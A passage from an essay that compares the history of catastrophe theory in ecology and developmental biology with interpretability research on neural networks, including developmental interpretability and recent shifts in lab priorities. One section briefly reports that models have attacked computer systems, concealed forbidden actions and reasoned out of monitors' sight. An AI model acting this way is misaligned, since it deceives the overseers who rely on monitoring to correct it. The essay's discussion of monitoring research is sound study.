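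That is better than fitting a surface to the observations that suggested it, but agreement with a simulation doesn't show that the surface describes a real forest. If ecologists had built the same mistaken beliefs about budworm into both models, the two would still agree.

Donald Ludwig, Jones and C. S. Holling put the idea into a short equation in 1978. In simplified units,

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/k) − x²/(1 + x²),

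where *x* is the density of budworm, *r* its growth rate and *k* the density the foliage could support. The last term is the number that birds eat. It is small when caterpillars are scarce, because birds look for other food, and levels off when the birds are full. Since there is one state variable, a potential exists automatically. The cusp has its tip at about k = 5.2 and r = 0.65, and for larger *k* there can be two stable densities. For example, with k = 10:

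| Change in *r* | Budworm density before the jump | Density after |
|---|---|---|
| Rises past 0.56 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| Falls past 0.38 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

As the trees grow, birds have more foliage to search, which raises *r* in these units until an outbreak starts. The caterpillars then strip the trees, *r* falls and the outbreak ends. Every term has a biological meaning that someone can check separately, so this model is much closer to Zeeman's catastrophe machine than to his model of dog aggression.

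The two-state model of spruce budworm outbreaks may still be wrong. In 1984 the ecologist Tomo Royama analysed long field records and rejected the two stable states. He attributed outbreaks to a slow cycle driven largely by parasites, disease and other causes of death among the larvae. Such a cycle, like the one between foxes and rabbits, has no potential function of the kind elementary catastrophe theory assumes. Ecologists argued for decades about what controls budworm numbers, but they had data relevant to the question.

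Dixon Jones was less reliable about other people's applications. The 1975 paper calls Zeeman's model of the nerve impulse a better predictor than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but neuroscientists kept using those equations.

### The return to cell development

Thom wanted to explain how an embryo's cells become different from one another. The biologist Conrad Waddington, who wrote a foreword to Thom's book, had pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. This landscape remained only a metaphor for decades.

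David Rand of Warwick, Eric Siggia and colleagues gave it a firmer basis in *Geometry of gene regulatory dynamics* (2021). Genes regulate one another in both directions and with unequal strength, so there is usually no potential in the strict sense. Dixon Jones had argued loosely that any system known to settle must have some function that decreases as it settles. Rand and colleagues made this argument rigorous using results by Smale, who had criticized Zeeman's social models in his review, and his co-workers. Under certain conditions, which exclude cycles, one can describe the system as moving downhill by choosing a suitable way of measuring distance. They then listed all the ways a cell can choose among three states when at most two controls vary.

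Thom's theorem describes what happens near the point where a valley disappears, but not which valley the cell rolls into next. That is the main question for an embryo, and the new list covers it.

Meritxell Sáez and colleagues tested the approach in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics during cell fate transitions* (2022). They exposed mouse stem cells to different combinations of signals that act through the WNT and FGF pathways. Over several days, they measured a few proteins in large numbers of single cells, sorted the cells into types from these measurements, and calculated the proportion of each type.

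To fit a landscape, they picked values for its parameters and simulated cells rolling through it with random disturbances. They compared the simulated proportions with the real ones, kept the values that came close, and repeated the process. This gave them a range of plausible landscapes instead of a single best one. The fitted landscape accurately predicted the proportions under signal combinations they had not used for fitting.

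They found two kinds of decision. In a "binary choice", the starting valley has an exit on each side, and the signals determine which one opens. In a "binary flip", the valley has a single exit, and the signals determine which of two destinations the route beyond it leads to. An early decision between front and rear tissue was a choice, and a later one between spinal cord and muscle-forming tissue was a flip. The flip depends on the shape of the whole landscape, so it isn't one of Thom's seven catastrophes.

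| | Zeeman's dog | Sáez and colleagues' stem cells |
|---|---|---|
| State | Attack, flight or something in between | Types defined by protein levels in single cells |
| Controls | Rage and fear, judged from mouth and ears | Signals that the experimenter adds |
| Randomness | Left out | Part of the model |
| Fit | Drawn by hand | Calculated, with a range of uncertainty |
| Test | None reported | Signal combinations left out of the fit |

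The work is limited because cells in a dish are simpler than an embryo, and the proportions of each cell type don't record the path that any one cell took. But the mathematics helped, because it reduced the possible landscapes to a short list before anyone fitted one. Biologists in 1975 could not have done this experiment, however good their mathematics was.

### What the US Navy was told to fund

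In 1979 a Navy research centre reported that catastrophe theory had not fulfilled its promise but that it was "far too early to dismiss the theory". The Office of Naval Research then paid for the review by Johnson and Lacher, who brought mathematicians and statisticians together with university administrators and recommended different treatment for different kinds of work:

- **Elementary catastrophe theory:** almost nothing, because mathematicians had essentially finished it.
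- **Statistical methods for detecting catastrophes in data:** support for five to ten years, because hardly any existed.
- **Differential equations with random terms:** long-term support.
- **Applied projects in social science:** support for three to five years, under strict conditions.
- **Studies of how to make organisations effective:** wait until the applied projects had shown whether the theory was useful in social science at all.

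Anyone proposing an application had to name the variables, explain how to measure them, and argue that the model was plausible. Johnson and Lacher also wanted competence in mathematics, statistics and social science, and doubted that one person would have all three. Zeeman and Stewart both reviewed a draft, so the panel was sympathetic to catastrophe theory. Its strictness about applications is more persuasive because of that sympathy, although its recommendation to keep spending is less so.

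Its conditions and warning signs translate easily.

| 1983 report | Proposal in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Name the variables | Name the network, the layer or parameters, and the quantity that forms the shape |
| Argue that the model is plausible | Explain why training would produce this structure |
| Say what can and should be measured | Separate what the team can calculate exactly from what it must estimate |
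| Say how | Show that the estimate is right on a network where the answer is known |
| Warning: confuses model with reality | Treats an idealised learner as if it were the training run |
| Warning: vague hypotheses | Uses "phase transition" without saying what would mark its borders |
| Warning: naive account of Thom's theorem | Cites a theorem without its conditions |
| Warning: large promises for little effort | Offers to detect deception on the basis of a toy network |

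A proposal in interpretability should include two items that the 1983 list leaves out: a simpler rival model and a result that would lead the team to stop.

### The record of developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is a good programme to judge this way, partly because its proponents acknowledge a debt to Thom. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed using singular learning theory to understand networks one phase transition at a time. In a footnote, they describe Thom's book as an "inspiring (if controversial)" programme that they expect to inform their own.

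The agenda meets most of the Navy's conditions. It names quantities to measure, including the learning coefficient λ. It argues that transitions in training and in the Bayesian posterior should be related because the same loss landscape shapes both. It also keeps the two distinct and concedes that transitions in training have "an unclear scientific status", since physicists don't speak of a phase transition in a single particle. But its promises are large. They begin with six months of "sanity checks" and extend to preventing a model from becoming deceptive, and eventually to reading a network's underlying program from the history of its transitions.

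| Plan in July 2023 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish analysing the toy model of superposition | Done within months. Training visited some of the arrangements that the posterior favours. |
| Analyse induction heads in the same way | Done in a small language model, where changes in λ matched a sensible series of stages. |
| Build finer measuring tools | Done. Susceptibilities let researchers choose training data that changed which bracket rule a network learned. |
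| Find out whether enough structure forms in transitions | Open |
| State how transitions in training relate to those in the posterior | Open in general |
| Warn of dangerous changes during training, or prevent them | The demonstrations concern brackets and repeated phrases, not deception. |

The team expected to know within six months whether the approach was worth pursuing. Three years later, the tools have done better than the central hypothesis, which is that networks learn mainly through phase transitions. The group now also uses the tools on finished networks, without following their development. One practical reason it has given for starting with development is that λ is a single number, and tracking it through training yields much more information. By Lakatos's standard the program is fairly healthy, because the tools have led to new experiments, but their usefulness is not evidence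 for the hypothesis.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too rare to matter, so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest, so large that each involves most of the network, or too isolated to combine into an account of the whole. Few research agendas include such a list, and this one would be better with numbers. For instance, a team could name 20 known structures in advance and mark the transitions using λ alone. If the transitions cover 30 percent of training, about 6 of the 20 structures should form during them by chance. Eleven or more would do so by chance less than 2 percent of the time, if the structures form independently and are equally likely to form at any point. Much structure forms early, so the team would have to adjust the baseline.

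Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the agenda and called it one of the most interesting in the field. But Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be the central object, because singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not transitions occur. Kosoy also found that the agenda lacked a link between ideal Bayesian learning and the gradient training engineers use, and an account of what makes real architectures special.

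The programme has since moved towards the first of these points. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents generalisation as the central mystery. Hoogland says that the group models gradient training as Bayesian learning, derives predictions and checks them on real networks, but admits that this leaves a gap. The approach is reasonable, though each success supports only the prediction tested. Hoogland also argues that data matters more than architecture, because different architectures often learn similar representations from the same data. This argument applies only to architectures that are already good enough, so it doesn't answer Kosoy, who wanted to know what makes them good enough.

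In a comment on the original agenda, John Wentworth thought it had undersold its value for safety. He argued that an observer can see where a network's behaviour is heading between transitions, so the sudden changes matter most, even if they are few. The agenda's value for safety then depends on detecting those changes in time. When asked in another comment whether one could see what a network was about to learn, co-author Daniel Murfet replied that λ had signalled transitions earlier than test performance did in the toy model, but that he didn't know whether this was early enough.

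### Two laboratories shorten their horizons

While this programme was building its tools, larger teams were losing patience with the search for complete explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for safety, and would measure its progress by experiment.

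Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some research that describes models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

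One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. A third is that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools, although the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

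Only the difficulty of complete explanation counts against it as an aim. Urgency is a reason to do something else first, but it would be just as good a reason if complete explanation were certain to succeed in 2040. The team's own study of line breaks gives some idea of the difficulty. It took a long series of experiments to explain how one model predicts when to start a new line, and the explanation still had gaps.

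### The case for patient theory

Hoogland defends slower work with a story about steam engines. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Engineers had improved engines by tinkering, and thermodynamics explained how heat and work are related only decades later.

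The story supports both sides. None of the committee's three measures required thermodynamics, and a safety valve would have done more for a passenger in 1818 than research funding. Early thermodynamics was also largely about getting more work out of a given amount of heat, which would count as capabilities research today. Hoogland includes catastrophe theory among the later sciences that explained why mechanical systems break suddenly. That is generous to catastrophe theory, because Euler had calculated when a column buckles long before the explosion.

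The same talk contains a better argument. Two networks can behave identically on all their training data but differently on other inputs, as the bracket networks did. Behavioural tests can't tell them apart unless the tests happen to include the right cases. A theory of which solution training selects might tell them apart, and no safety valve does that. Monitoring a network's internals is a partial substitute for such a theory, but someone still has to know which internal differences matter.

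So the two kinds of work are alternatives for only some purposes, but they also compete for people, who are split unevenly between them. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of only 10 to 50 full-time people work in this area.

### Staying too long and leaving too early

Sparse autoencoders show how a field can stay with an idea too long. Many interpretability researchers worked on them for years, mostly judging them by how well they reconstructed activations and how sensible their latents looked. In 2025 the DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says the team learned little from its work on them in early 2024. Researchers could have compared them with a simple classifier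 much sooner.

The same history may contain the opposite mistake. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to methods like sparse autoencoders because they gave up on individual neurons too easily. In one famous example, a circuit in an image network seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now says that nothing in the network uses the hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

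Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function for a neuron. If the hypothesis is right, much of a field abandoned its simplest method for several years because of a few striking examples. Economists dropped catastrophe theory in much the same way, and Rosser thought they went too far.

A rough calculation helps weigh the two errors. Suppose one framework in five is sound, and 80 percent of sound frameworks and 30 percent of fads pass a good test.

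| Result so far | Chance that the framework is sound |
|---|---|
| No test | 20% |
| Passed once | 40% |
| Passed twice | 64% |
| Failed once | 6.7% |
| Failed twice | 2% |

After one failure, further work is worthwhile only if success would be worth at least 15 times what the work costs. After two failures, success would have to be worth at least 50 times the cost. A small group of theorists can meet that standard when a large laboratory team can't, because its work costs less, so a funder should usually reduce a struggling framework's funding before ending it. A few mathematicians and biologists kept catastrophe theory going for decades at low cost, and their successors had something to build on when biologists learned to measure single cells.

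If nobody runs a test, the estimate in the table stays at 20 percent however many papers appear. Many of Zeeman's social models went untested through the 1970s. Developmental interpretability's tools have passed some tests, which justifies funding more work, and the cost is low at the field's present size. The framework's central hypothesis still needs a harder test. The next large grant could require the team to choose an unfinished training run and publish a forecast of when the next transition will come and what the network will learn in it.
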